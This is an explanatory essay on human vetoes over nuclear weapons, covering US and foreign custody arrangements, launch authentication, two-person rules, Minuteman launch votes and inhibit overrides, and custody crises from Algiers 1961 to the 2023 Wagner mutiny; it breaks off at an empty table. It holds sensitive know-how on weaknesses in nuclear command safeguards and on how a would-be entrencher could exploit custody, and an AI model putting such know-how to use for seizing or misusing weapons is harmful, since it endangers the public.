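# Human vetoes in the custody and launch of nuclear weapons

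## What a human veto over nuclear weapons is

A human veto over nuclear weapons is a person's practical power to stop a nuclear weapon from being released or fired, whether or not any law grants that power. Guards watch over the weapons, officers relay the order to use them, and crews unlock and launch them. At several of these points, someone could halt the process by not doing their part.

Governments have usually worried about the wrong person using a nuclear weapon, such as a junior officer acting without orders, an ally that seizes a bomb stationed at its airfield, or a thief. Most of the devices that stop a junior officer would not stop a head of state who gives the order himself.

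Outsiders can follow the American chain more closely than most, although the public accounts rely on interviews and former officers and differ on some details. About 250 separate ground, air and space systems support the president's power to order nuclear use, according to some estimates repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but only a few people are at the decisive points.

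### From storage to launch

The chain starts with custody, the physical possession and guarding of warheads. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, defines custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon's transfer and movement and access to it. Custody is separate from the authority to order use, which the president has without ever handling a weapon and which the airmen who guard a bomb store lack. The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone is near a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The president can also change who has custody, under a federal statute quoted in Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020). It allows him to direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the military for whatever use he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense".

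American missiles on alert already carry their warheads, so custody adds no delay to a launch. It can add delay when warheads are stored separately. Early in a crisis, Russia would probably have to move warheads to its bases from one of its twelve central storage sites, according to *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023). For those weapons, the people who open the stores and drive the trucks must also act before a launch order can be carried out.

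The next stage is warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute, and ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, confirm the track some minutes later. Teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they are confident enough, duty officers bring the president and whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and his options.

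The president then decides. He has sole authority, so he can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. A military aide stays near him with the "football", a briefcase that holds a menu of prepared strikes. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), it also holds secure communications equipment, though other accounts contradict this. Blair (2018) reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that, in exercises and in real alerts over North Korean missiles, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

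Officers in the Pentagon's war room, the National Military Command Center, then confirm the president's identity by challenging him to read a code from the "biscuit", a card he carries. He does not carry launch codes, although popular accounts often say he does. The officers then write the emergency action message, a coded text that Knight-Boyle puts at about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The war room sends it directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews.

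Launch crews open a safe and compare the codes in a launch order with those on a sealed card. If the codes match, the crews treat the order as the president's. They cannot fire without codes from outside, and some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Designers also leave one signal out of the warhead, so that a person has to enter it, as proof of human intent, before power can reach the firing system.

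The last step is carrying out the launch order. Two officers in each underground Minuteman crew turn their keys together, and on a submarine four people must take part. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

The whole procedure has been shaped by the possibility of a surprise Russian attack, in which all of this has to fit into less than half an hour. The timings below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019). Russian warheads would begin to explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30.

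| Link | Who acts | Minutes after the Russian launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | 1 to 4 |
| Conference and briefing | Advisers within reach; head of Strategic Command | 4 to 10 |
| Decision | The president | 10 to 17 |
| Authentication | The president and the war room | 17 to 17.5 |
| Transmission | The war room, or a backup command post | 18 to 20 |
| Checking codes, unlocking, sending launch signals | Missile crews (submarine and bomber crews check the codes at the same time) | 20 to 22 |
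| Missiles leave their silos | Nobody can now intervene | 22 to 27 |
| Submarines begin firing | Submarine crews | 35 to 40 |

Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the facts and decide, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best.

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second case, the president orders a strike that no incoming attack has prompted. The order travels through the same links, but without the deadline an attack would impose, people along the way have time to ask what is going on. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked, starting with his own operations centre. They have that time only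 before the order goes out. By Blair's figures, as many as 400 silo-based missiles could be in the air less than five minutes after the president gives it.

### Negative and positive control

Negative control is the set of measures that keep weapons from being fired without a valid order, and positive control is the set that makes sure they fire when one comes. American officials also use "positive control" to mean secure possession of the weapon itself. The Department of Energy's *Use Control*, a one-sentence definition, calls for both timely authorised use and preventing or delaying an unauthorised detonation.

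Nuclear weapons must always work on command and never otherwise, which Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The two requirements conflict because every safeguard against unauthorized use can also block an authorized launch. Withholding a launch code stops a rogue officer, but a loyal officer may then fail to receive it when needed. Requiring a second signature stops a madman, but it also stops a lawful launch if the second signatory is dead or out of reach. Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced by the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concluded that the American commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

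A state can choose whether to accept more risk of unauthorised use or more risk of being unable to retaliate. Leaders who fear losing their weapons to a first strike can predelegate, giving subordinates advance authority to fire in stated circumstances. This speeds up the response but removes a layer of permission. If leaders fear their own officers, they keep tight central control of the weapons, often storing warheads apart from missiles, and accept that an enemy who kills the leadership may prevent any retaliation. Arceneaux traces the tightest form of central control mainly to political distrust of the military. He also distinguishes the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. An officer with an assembled, unlocked weapon always has the ability, whatever his orders, and a code lock removes it while leaving the weapon in his possession.

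### The right to refuse, the ability to refuse, and the effect

Discussions of whether someone "could refuse" a nuclear order tend not to distinguish between whether the law permits refusal, whether it is physically possible, and what its consequences would be. The positions of three groups of Americans show how loosely these can be related.

Military law requires the officers of a missile crew to disobey an unlawful order, but disobeying a lawful one can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in war. They can physically refuse, since nobody can turn the keys for them from the next chair. But they sit underground with a short coded message and don't know why it was sent, so, as Knight-Boyle points out, they have no basis for judging whether the order is lawful. In most cases refusal would also achieve little, because other crews can launch the same missiles.

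The head of Strategic Command is in nearly the reverse position. He sees the warning data, so he would know whether an attack had prompted the order, and he can argue with the president during the conference. But the war room sends the order directly to the crews, and he receives it at the same time they do. He could send a message canceling the order, but Blair judged that it would almost certainly arrive too late.

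An officer in the war room has to turn the president's words into a message that crews will accept. If nobody there does, the crews receive no valid order, at least until the president reaches another command post. These officers have no right to block a lawful order, but they may well have the power to, and by the definition above that power is a veto. The defence secretary is more senior but has no veto in the launch procedure. He advises if asked, and the order does not need his confirmation.

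Legal rights still matter because an officer who believes the law supports him is more likely to act. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Kehler similarly said that the officer who takes the call should ask for more information rather than say no.

### Consents in series and in parallel

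Whether a refusal can prevent a launch depends largely on whether everyone involved must consent. On a submarine, four people must consent (the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer), so any one of them can prevent that submarine from launching. Minuteman missiles require the consent of only some crews. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch them, so the launch could go ahead even if all six officers in the other three crews refused.

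A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether an order needs everyone's cooperation or only one person's. Suppose each of four people independently goes along with a valid order 99% of the time and a wrongful one 50% of the time. If all four must cooperate, an arrangement in series, the chance that an order gets through is p⁴, where p is the chance that one person goes along with it. A valid order then succeeds about 96% of the time and a wrongful one about 6%. If any one of the four is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, so a valid order almost never fails, but a wrongful one gets through about 94% of the time. This is the always/never dilemma again, since requiring all four to cooperate stops more wrongful orders but also more valid ones.

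This calculation overstates the protection from a series arrangement, because it assumes that people can tell a wrongful order from a valid one. If the wrongful order carries genuine codes, a crew has no more reason to refuse it than any other order. Each of the four people then passes it 99 times in 100, and all four together let it through 96 times in 100. Adding people who see only the same message adds very little protection. A message can also mislead them without a rogue president. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

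A launch can require the consent of several people within one unit, while other units can launch without that unit. Any one of four people can stop a submarine from launching, but other submarines, the silos and the bombers have the same order and can still carry it out. Vetoes over a single weapon are therefore much more common than vetoes over a whole strike.

Arceneaux describes a Russian procedure that requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act jointly. The minister and the chief can each veto the president's launch order only if it cannot, in practice, go out without all three. If any one of the three can send the order alone, including the two officials makes a launch easier.

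### Checks on subordinates and checks on the ruler

In the United States, guards, two-person teams, code locks and devices that wreck a warhead's components when someone tampers with it all serve to keep nuclear weapons from people who lack a valid order. Valid orders come from the president. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs these safeguards, lists a nuclear detonation "not authorized by the President" as a form of "deliberate unauthorized use". A detonation that the president has authorised falls outside that category, whatever else may be wrong with it.

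Knight-Boyle makes the same distinction. She finds the system strongly protected against accident and unauthorised launch, but protected against an unlawful or reckless presidential order only by people's respect for procedure and willingness to stand firm. Controls that stop officers from firing alone can even strengthen the ruler, because they leave more of the ability to fire at the top. Blair counted this as a virtue of the American system because it keeps civilians in charge, but also listed as a liability that no one could veto a deranged commander-in-chief.

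The president has all the authority to launch nuclear weapons but cannot fire them alone, because the codes that unlock them are in the command centres and his card only identifies him. The locks stop thousands of people in the field from firing the weapons without a code, but they also make the president depend on the small number of officers who can send it. Any practical check on him has to start with people like those officers.

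### What a would-be entrencher might want

A would-be entrencher is a ruler or faction trying to make its hold on power permanent. It may have several uses for strategic weapons, most of which do not involve firing one. For example, the weapons can make foreign governments hesitate to intervene, for fear of a nuclear strike. This works only if outsiders believe that everyone in the chain of command, down to the launch crews, would obey the entrencher.

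Keeping nuclear weapons from rivals takes less cooperation than launching them. Loyal guards at the storage sites and bases may be enough, whether or not launch crews would obey.

A third benefit of controlling nuclear weapons is recognition as the country's leader. Authentication is meant to confirm that the caller is the president, so in a disputed succession, the person the command centre accepts has a claim to be head of state that his rivals lack. Foreign governments worried about stray warheads also have a reason to deal with whoever seems to control them. An officer who would never launch a weapon for a usurper might still help him gain recognition by guarding his warheads or answering his calls.

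## Who physically holds the warheads

The oldest check on the use of a nuclear weapon is to keep it away from the people who would fire it. A bomber crew without a bomb has to get one from someone who can ask questions, wait for the proper signature or refuse. This check no longer applies once a warhead is on its missile, because nobody has to hand it over.

### How the American military got custody

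The US Army first took formal possession of nuclear material on 13 July 1945, when a general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test device. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred custody of all atomic weapons from the armed forces to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians. The military then spent two decades getting the weapons back. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the main record of that effort.

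The military argued that it needed custody of the bombs to be ready to use them. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces to the AEC, said in November 1947 that the forces could be prepared at all times only if they had the finished bombs. General Kenneth Nichols added in 1948 that men who would use the bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. He also wanted a single line of command from the president to the fighting unit, because answering to two authorities would cause confusion.

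David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, doubted the military's claims and replied that only the president could change the arrangement. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed the transfer because the early bombs needed constant inspection and testing, and he thought soldiers could not learn to spot what needed improving. Both positions also rested on a constitutional argument that such a destructive force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president.

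The dispute over custody became urgent when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the bombs in the United States, and the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to hand the stockpile over to the military. Truman refused, calling custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities".

The civilians had limited physical control over the weapons. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, about 200 of whom were guards. The soldiers also inspected and maintained the bombs under AEC supervision. If their commander had decided to take the weapons, the AEC's staff could have protested and raised the alarm, but they could hardly have stopped him. By 1951 at least one member of the AEC considered its custody "an empty concept".

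Civilian custody did even less to restrain the president, since the law let him order the weapons handed over to the military. In the spring of 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for a few nuclear components. He called the White House and learned that Truman had already decided to approve the request.

The design of the early bombs provided a more solid barrier. Their nuclear core, or capsule, was a separate part, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. From 1950 the military kept bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out if the president approved. An officer overseas therefore could not start a nuclear war on his own. Successive presidents then gave up this barrier in stages.

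| Year | What passed to the military | What the AEC kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without cores, for use overseas | All the cores |
| 1951 | A small number of cores, sent to Guam | Nearly all the cores |
| 1953 | Cores to match the bombs on carriers and at bases where Washington alone could decide | The rest of the stockpile |
| 1955 | Some thermonuclear weapons | Every weapon above 600 kilotons, including those on military bases |
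| 1959 | All weapons at military bases and on ships, about 82% of the total | A reserve at storage sites |
| 1967 | Every finished weapon | None |

Civilian custody shrank mainly because handovers to the military took time. Crews had to insert the cores of the large mid-1950s bombs before loading the weapons onto aircraft. If they loaded a bomb before the president released its core, they had to unload it to insert the core. A bomber that fled its base with an incomplete bomb had to land before it could attack. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays in the transfer procedure.

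President Eisenhower dealt with the delays in 1956 by making the transfer automatic. Once a senior commander declared a defence emergency, the AEC's custodians had to release every finished weapon without asking questions or waiting for the president's specific approval. In 1960 an agreement took the decision away from these commanders and required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them, accompanied by a code word.

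Civilian custodians also posed a security problem at sea, because an enemy could infer from their presence what a ship was carrying. The AEC therefore appointed the ship's commanding officer as its custodian. The bombs formally stayed in civilian custody, but the officer who would take them to war now held them for the AEC.

By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission held only about 6% of the stockpile, all of it at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the rest, which would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year, and President Johnson agreed in February 1967. By then, missiles in silos and submarines already carried their warheads, and the time to decide had shrunk from hours to minutes. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concluded that civilian custody of those warheads would have seriously weakened the American deterrent.

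American custody still mattered in Europe, where the United States stored warheads for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. The rule was that nobody should be able to reach a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force". But the allies wanted weapons ready for quick use, and by early 1960 NATO's commander had allowed some squadrons to keep two aircraft on fifteen-minute alert. Chet Holifield, a congressman on the committee that oversaw atomic energy, accepted that an American guard beside an armed allied aircraft had something close to custody, but he was certain that this ended when the aircraft took off.

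Some weapons could have been taken with little force. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that in 1960 Holifield's committee found weapons in Europe guarded only by one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The discovery helped bring in code locks.

### The Soviet custodians

The Soviet Union at first gave the warheads to its political police. According to Western sources cited by the Federation of American Scientists, the KGB stored and transported nuclear charges separately from the missiles and aircraft until the late 1960s. An officer who wanted to use a nuclear weapon without orders would therefore have needed help from the KGB, which also ran a large network of informers inside the armed forces.

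KGB custody of the warheads protected the Soviet leadership from the army for as long as the KGB was loyal. The KGB had given up physical control of the warheads long before August 1991, when its chairman helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, though it had remained involved in nuclear control.

The 12th Main Directorate of Russia's Defence Ministry has custody of the warheads today. FAS's *12th Main Directorate* describes it as the main military organisation responsible for nuclear munitions. Stalin created it in 1947 to supervise nuclear tests. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007), the state nuclear agency Rosatom builds the warheads and hands them to the directorate, which transports, guards and maintains them and eventually returns them for dismantling.

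A missile or air force commander whose warheads are in storage still has to get them from a separate body of troops, but those troops now belong to the same ministry as he does. The arrangement can stop a colonel from acting alone, but a defence minister who wanted the warheads released would be giving orders to both the troops holding them and the commander receiving them.

### Separate storage in Asia

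China, India and Pakistan have traditionally kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. As with Russia's stored warheads, people would have to release and move them before a launch, and technicians would then attach them to the missiles, a step called mating. A sudden movement of warheads might also alert others in the government.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that in January 2025 China had deployed 24 of its roughly 600 warheads, while India had deployed none of its 180 and Pakistan none of its 170. SIPRI counts a warhead as deployed if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, so some of China's 24 may not have been mounted on missiles. None of the three governments publishes these numbers, so outsiders have to infer them from bases, missile types and exercises.

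China and India seem to be moving towards higher readiness. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. Those missiles may not have warheads, but without them they would be of little use in the quick retaliation that the Pentagon thinks China is preparing for. India is introducing missiles in sealed canisters, which can travel with the warhead already attached. Missile submarines are another reason to keep warheads on missiles, because a submarine on patrol cannot go back to a depot for them.

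When a country mounts its warheads on delivery systems in peacetime, the unit that stores them consents to hand them over months or years before any crisis, without knowing what they will be used for. The launch crew may still refuse a launch order, but the storage unit can no longer stop the launch by withholding the warheads.

The protection that separate storage offers also depends on who runs the store. In Pakistan the prime minister has chaired the body that controls nuclear weapons, yet Sokolski and Tertrais write that few doubt the military would have the final say. Separate storage there may stop a rogue officer, but the top generals control both the warheads and the missiles.

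### Algiers, April 1961

Custody has come under pressure several times, and the best-documented case is French. On the night of 21 April 1961, generals who opposed Algerian independence began a revolt, and by morning they held Algiers. Soldiers and scientists were at the time preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara.

Paris ordered General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group, to detonate the device on or after 24 April, although the scientists had recently postponed the test to 1 May because they needed more time. Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt and a fellow air force general, telephoned Thiry and asked him to wait. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe told him to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer, and by some accounts he sided with the rebels for a day before changing his mind. He fired the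 device at dawn on 25 April. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

Historians disagree about why the test went ahead so quickly. The strategist Donald Brennan, relying on an unnamed senior official in the French nuclear programme, wrote in 1968 that France had exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins repeated the story for years, then talked to former French intelligence officials and decided that it was untrue.

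Tertrais, in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, rejects both versions and argues that President de Gaulle brought the test forward to show that he was still in charge. De Gaulle's defence minister and two other officials remembered it the same way. If de Gaulle had feared that the device would be captured, he could have had it destroyed at once.

The people at Reggan feared that the device would be captured. The colonel in charge of the site distrusted the armoured troops who had come for an exercise, and he kept them out in the desert sun on a pretext. The technical director sent a heavily guarded decoy convoy to the test tower while an engineer drove the device's core there in his Citroën 2CV. Thiry also had a scientific reason to hurry, because the rising heat was making the instruments unreliable. The test largely failed, with estimates in a classified French report putting the yield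 at 0.7 to 1.2 kilotons, compared with the 6 to 18 that the scientists expected.

Thiry's group held the device throughout. Some of the 424 soldiers at the exercise might have seized it, but Tertrais found no evidence that they meant to. To seize it themselves, the rebels in Algiers would have had to spare a regiment and risk a battle at the base. Even then they would not have had a usable weapon, because the machinery that assembled the device was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores, and they would have had to build a new way to set it off.

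They could still have used the device for blackmail, or to show that they, rather than de Gaulle, controlled the most powerful symbol of the French state. Thiry therefore had a choice that neither side could make for him. He could have used the weather as an excuse to delay de Gaulle's test, but he fired the device, which ensured that Challe would never have it.

### The Soviet collapse, 1990–1992

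In January 1990 Azerbaijani nationalists reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons near Baku. According to Nikolai Sokov, in another chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, a crowd of civilians blocked the runway when bombers came to take the weapons away, and the airmen heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The lead captain had his aircraft's cannon fired into the concrete, moving the fire slowly towards the crowd until people ran, and the bombers took off. Sokov's account comes from one anonymous participant, and a second source confirmed only the outline, so the details are uncertain.

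The 12th Main Directorate had custody of the weapons, but in practice their safety depended on an air crew that had to improvise. Nobody knows whether the attackers could have set off a weapon. In response, Moscow began pulling nuclear weapons out of almost all the smaller Soviet republics.

Ukraine was a harder case because it had long-range missiles and bombers as well as smaller weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, some officers in charge of those forces swore allegiance to Ukraine. This gave the Ukrainian government control over some missiles or aircraft, though reportedly not the ability to arm their warheads.

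### Incirlik, July 2016

Analysts believed in 2016 that the United States stored about 50 B61 bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces also use. American airmen held the bombs in underground vaults inside the aircraft shelters. During the attempted coup of 15 July, tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled fighters that the plotters were flying over Ankara. The Turkish authorities cut the base's outside power for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van.

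No public evidence suggests that anyone tried to take the bombs. The plotters would have had to defeat the American guards, break into the vaults and then get past the code locks. But under NATO's custody rules, the host country had been responsible since the 1950s for protecting the storage sites from outside attack, and the Turkish commander at Incirlik was among the suspects. Turkish troops around the base could also have trapped the Americans and their bombs inside, giving a new regime leverage even if it never opened a vault.

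### Wagner, June 2023

When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied against Russia's military leaders on 23 June 2023, most of its fighters headed for Rostov and Moscow. Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's head of military intelligence, later told Reuters that a smaller group had reached Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage site guarded by the 12th Main Directorate. He said the fighters wanted small Soviet-era nuclear devices and that only the closed doors had stopped them.

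Reuters traced a Wagner column to a town about 100 kilometres from the depot but could not confirm that it went any further. American officials said they had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. Budanov's claim needs more support than it has had, because Ukraine was at war with Russia and had an interest in making it look weak.

If the fighters did reach the depot, they would have had to get past its guards and into the bunkers, then find weapons that still worked and people who knew how to arm them. The mutiny lasted about a day. Threatening to hold the depot would have taken much less time and skill than using anything inside it.

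## Two-person rules and launch votes

Once a warhead is on its missile, the next check is another person, in the same room or in another launch centre. The two-person rule and the Minuteman launch votes let people stop a colleague who acts without orders.

### The Two-Person Concept

The U.S. Air Force calls its two-person rule the Two-Person Concept. The instruction that sets it out, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), applies it to nuclear weapons, the systems that launch them and certain critical components, such as devices that hold codes.

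Two people count as a team under the two-person rule only if their commander has authorised them and each has passed reliability screening, completed the training and been assigned to that particular task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect promptly an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. A cook watching a technician open a warhead would not qualify, because he could not recognise a mistake.

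The team works in a no-lone zone. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which the 2020 instruction replaced, defined this as a place where at least two authorised people must be present during any operation or task. Units mark the zone at its internal entry points but put up no signs outside, presumably to avoid showing intruders where to look. Someone who does not qualify, such as an electrician, may enter for a specific job only with a full two-person team as escort. The guard who controls the entrance cannot serve as the second member of a team inside.

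A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had a chance to tamper with a weapon, even if they did not touch it. Anyone who detects a violation must report it. Losing sight of a colleague is not automatically a violation. For example, one of three people working together may use a lavatory inside the zone if the others know where he is and he cannot reach the weapon from there. Teams may also depart from the rule in an emergency that threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

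Under the 2013 instruction, the rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" carry out an unauthorised act. The 2020 version aims only to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since a second person can raise the alarm or intervene but may also be overpowered, bribed or fooled. The rule also cannot apply in the usual way to the pilot of a single-seat aircraft, who is alone with the bomb after take-off. The instruction bars pilots with only interim certification from flying such an aircraft with nuclear weapons on board.

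The same principle applies to locks and codes. A store for critical components may have two padlocks on each entrance, so that no one person can open both. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits any individual, and any team that carries or installs codes, from having access to a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

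### Personnel reliability screening

The rule works only if at least one of the two people is trustworthy, so the military also screens them. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the screening covers people who handle nuclear weapons, have access to them or control other people's access. It also covers anyone with access to the sealed authenticators, the cards that crews use to check whether an order is genuine.

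Supervisors and other monitors look for signs that someone is mentally, physically or personally unfit for nuclear duty. According to Wiese's Air Force public affairs article, *The myth of the big red button*, the programme aims to remove people who would be more likely to attempt a launch without the president's order, as well as those "less likely to turn keys when ordered".

The second aim bears on the human veto, because the people the programme tries to keep away from the launch keys include the officers most likely to refuse an order. The best-known example is Harold Hering, whose missile career ended in the 1970s after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Wiese does not say how many people the programme removes on these grounds. The programme probably misses many potential refusers, since an officer who would refuse only an obviously senseless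 order may never have reason to say so, or may not know it.

### From the order to the launch vote

Five crews control a Minuteman squadron, each from its own launch centre. Two accounts for visitors, the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* and the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, describe how a crew would have launched the older Minuteman II. An alarm would sound and a coded message would come over the loudspeakers. After verifying it, the officers would unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and take out two keys. They would strap themselves into their chairs in case of a nuclear strike on the centre. The commander would then read out the codes one character at a time, and the deputy would check and repeat each one.

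Today's crews follow much the same sequence with the Minuteman III. Both officers must authenticate the order before they send any command to the missiles. Since 1977, the Air Force has allowed one officer at a time to sleep during a shift, but both must be awake when the authenticators are out of their locked container or someone has opened the documents that contain code values.

The crew first enables the missiles by sending a code that makes them ready to accept a launch command. Major Christopher Picinni, who worked with the codes, told Wiese that enabling a missile was like cocking a single-action pistol.

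The officers then turn their keys. On the Minuteman II, the two keyholes were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. On the current consoles, the crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which one officer does not have enough hands to do. The two operators each used both hands when they demonstrated this to journalists at Vandenberg Space Force Base, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *ICBM test a work of human as well as technical coordination*.

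This joint action sends one launch vote, and the missiles wait for a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The Fletcher Committee's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), which the Air Force commissioned before any Minuteman had gone on alert, explains how the original equipment counted votes. Each silo's electronics identified the centre that sent a launch command and rejected any further launch commands from that centre, so a crew could not vote twice. The silos also relayed valid commands to one another, so a vote could reach the whole squadron even if an attack had cut many of the cables.

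The current safety rules suggest that one crew can launch by itself in some circumstances, although Picinni told Wiese that it could not. The rules set a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, to give other centres time to notice a single launch command and block it. A minimum delay would make little sense unless a lone vote could eventually take effect if nobody blocked it. The 1961 design worked this way, with a delay of six hours, so that one surviving centre could still launch the squadron after an attack had destroyed the other four.

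### Inhibiting a launch and overriding the inhibit

The U.S. Air Force requires crews to start sending an inhibit command, which blocks the launch, immediately if their displays show an unauthorised command to enable or launch. At least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If one centre could launch a missile and no other centre could stop it, someone has to go to the silo and lock the missile in a safe position by hand.

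If only one centre in a squadron can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew normally loses the launch code but keeps the inhibit code, so it can stop a launch but not start one. At higher states of alert, headquarters can allow launch codes back into that centre, and the emergency rules then call for four officers there rather than two. The Air Force thus accepts a temporary loss of launch capability in peacetime but is less willing to do so as war approaches.

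An inhibit command could also block a genuine order. If its effect were indefinite, an enemy agent or a dissenting officer in one centre could disable the squadron's 50 missiles. In the 1961 design, an inhibit suspended the first launch command, but a second launch command started the countdown anyway. An appendix to the Fletcher Committee's report explains this as a precaution against an enemy agent. Wiese describes the same arrangement in the modern force, in which several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

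A crew that wants to prevent an authorised launch can therefore withhold its vote, which achieves nothing if two other crews vote, or send an inhibit command, which the others can override. The published safety rules do not specify what would happen if three crews kept sending inhibits while two voted.

Even a refusal by all five crews might not prevent a launch. Picinni told Wiese that if every missile officer in the complex were compromised, the missiles could accept launch commands by radio from an aircraft. The crews normally keep the aircraft locked out, and the safety rules forbid them to let a "hold-off timer" reach zero without authorisation. This suggests that the aircraft gains access if the crews stop resetting the timer because they have died or walked away.

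### What worried the Fletcher committee

The committee, led by James Fletcher, inherited the launch votes and the inhibit command from the existing design and found a serious flaw in how they worked together. If one crew sent a launch command and another inhibited it, the missiles stayed ready to fire on one more launch command from a different centre instead of returning to normal. Some crews might not have known this. The officers would also have just seen what looked like the start of a war, and the committee expected them to be "quite trigger happy". It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay, as long as no single officer could use this to block a launch permanently.

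The committee also argued that two people were not enough for Minuteman, because a mistake or a conspiracy could launch 50 missiles at once. It called the two-person requirement a "rule of thumb" borrowed from other nuclear operations. One proposal was to post one or more officers in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut power to the missile's igniter. The Air Force's missile developers objected that this would double the cost of operating the missile over five years, and that a person at the silo would be difficult to protect from attack.

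The committee settled for a cheaper alternative, a separate enabling system worked by switches in the existing launch centres. Each centre would enable ten missiles. The proposed design weakened this safeguard to preserve the ability to retaliate. A missile that lost the signal from its centre would become enabled rather than safe, because otherwise one explosion that cut the cables around a centre could have disabled ten missiles.

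The committee also worried about two ways one person could defeat a rule requiring two people or two votes. First, an officer might coerce his partner, so the committee wanted a simple wall between them that would keep them out of each other's sight during a launch. Second, a lone maintenance worker could reach the decoders inside a silo, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, generate both votes himself. The committee recommended that the equipment erase its codes as soon as anyone gained access to it.

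The committee suspected that Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, had similar problems and recommended a similar review. An officer who refuses can do more to prevent a launch from his submarine than a missile officer can to prevent one by his squadron, because all four people in the submarine's launch procedure must consent. But if all four agreed to launch without orders, no neighbouring crew could inhibit their missiles, and the main remaining obstacle would be that they need codes from outside.

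### A simple model

A simple model shows how the voting arrangement affects unauthorised and authorised launches. Suppose a squadron has five crews of two officers, every officer decides independently, and the missiles launch if at least two crews vote to launch. The model leaves out inhibit commands, the one-vote timer and the aircraft.

Suppose first that each officer, independently of the others, would turn the keys without orders with probability 0.001. The chance that both officers in a given crew would do so is 0.001², or one in a million. Five crews form ten possible pairs, so the chance that at least two of the five crews would do so is about 10 × 0.001⁴, or one in 100 billion.

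Now suppose that a valid order arrives and each officer refuses it with probability 0.3. A crew turns its keys only if both officers obey, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The launch fails if no crew votes or if exactly one does, so the chance that it succeeds is:

1 − 0.51⁵ − 5 × 0.49 × 0.51⁴ ≈ 0.80

The order goes through about 80% of the time even though each crew votes slightly less than half the time. The table compares this with a chain of five people who must all consent.

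| Chance that each person refuses | Chance that a crew votes | Squadron launches | Order passes five people in series |
|---|---|---|---|
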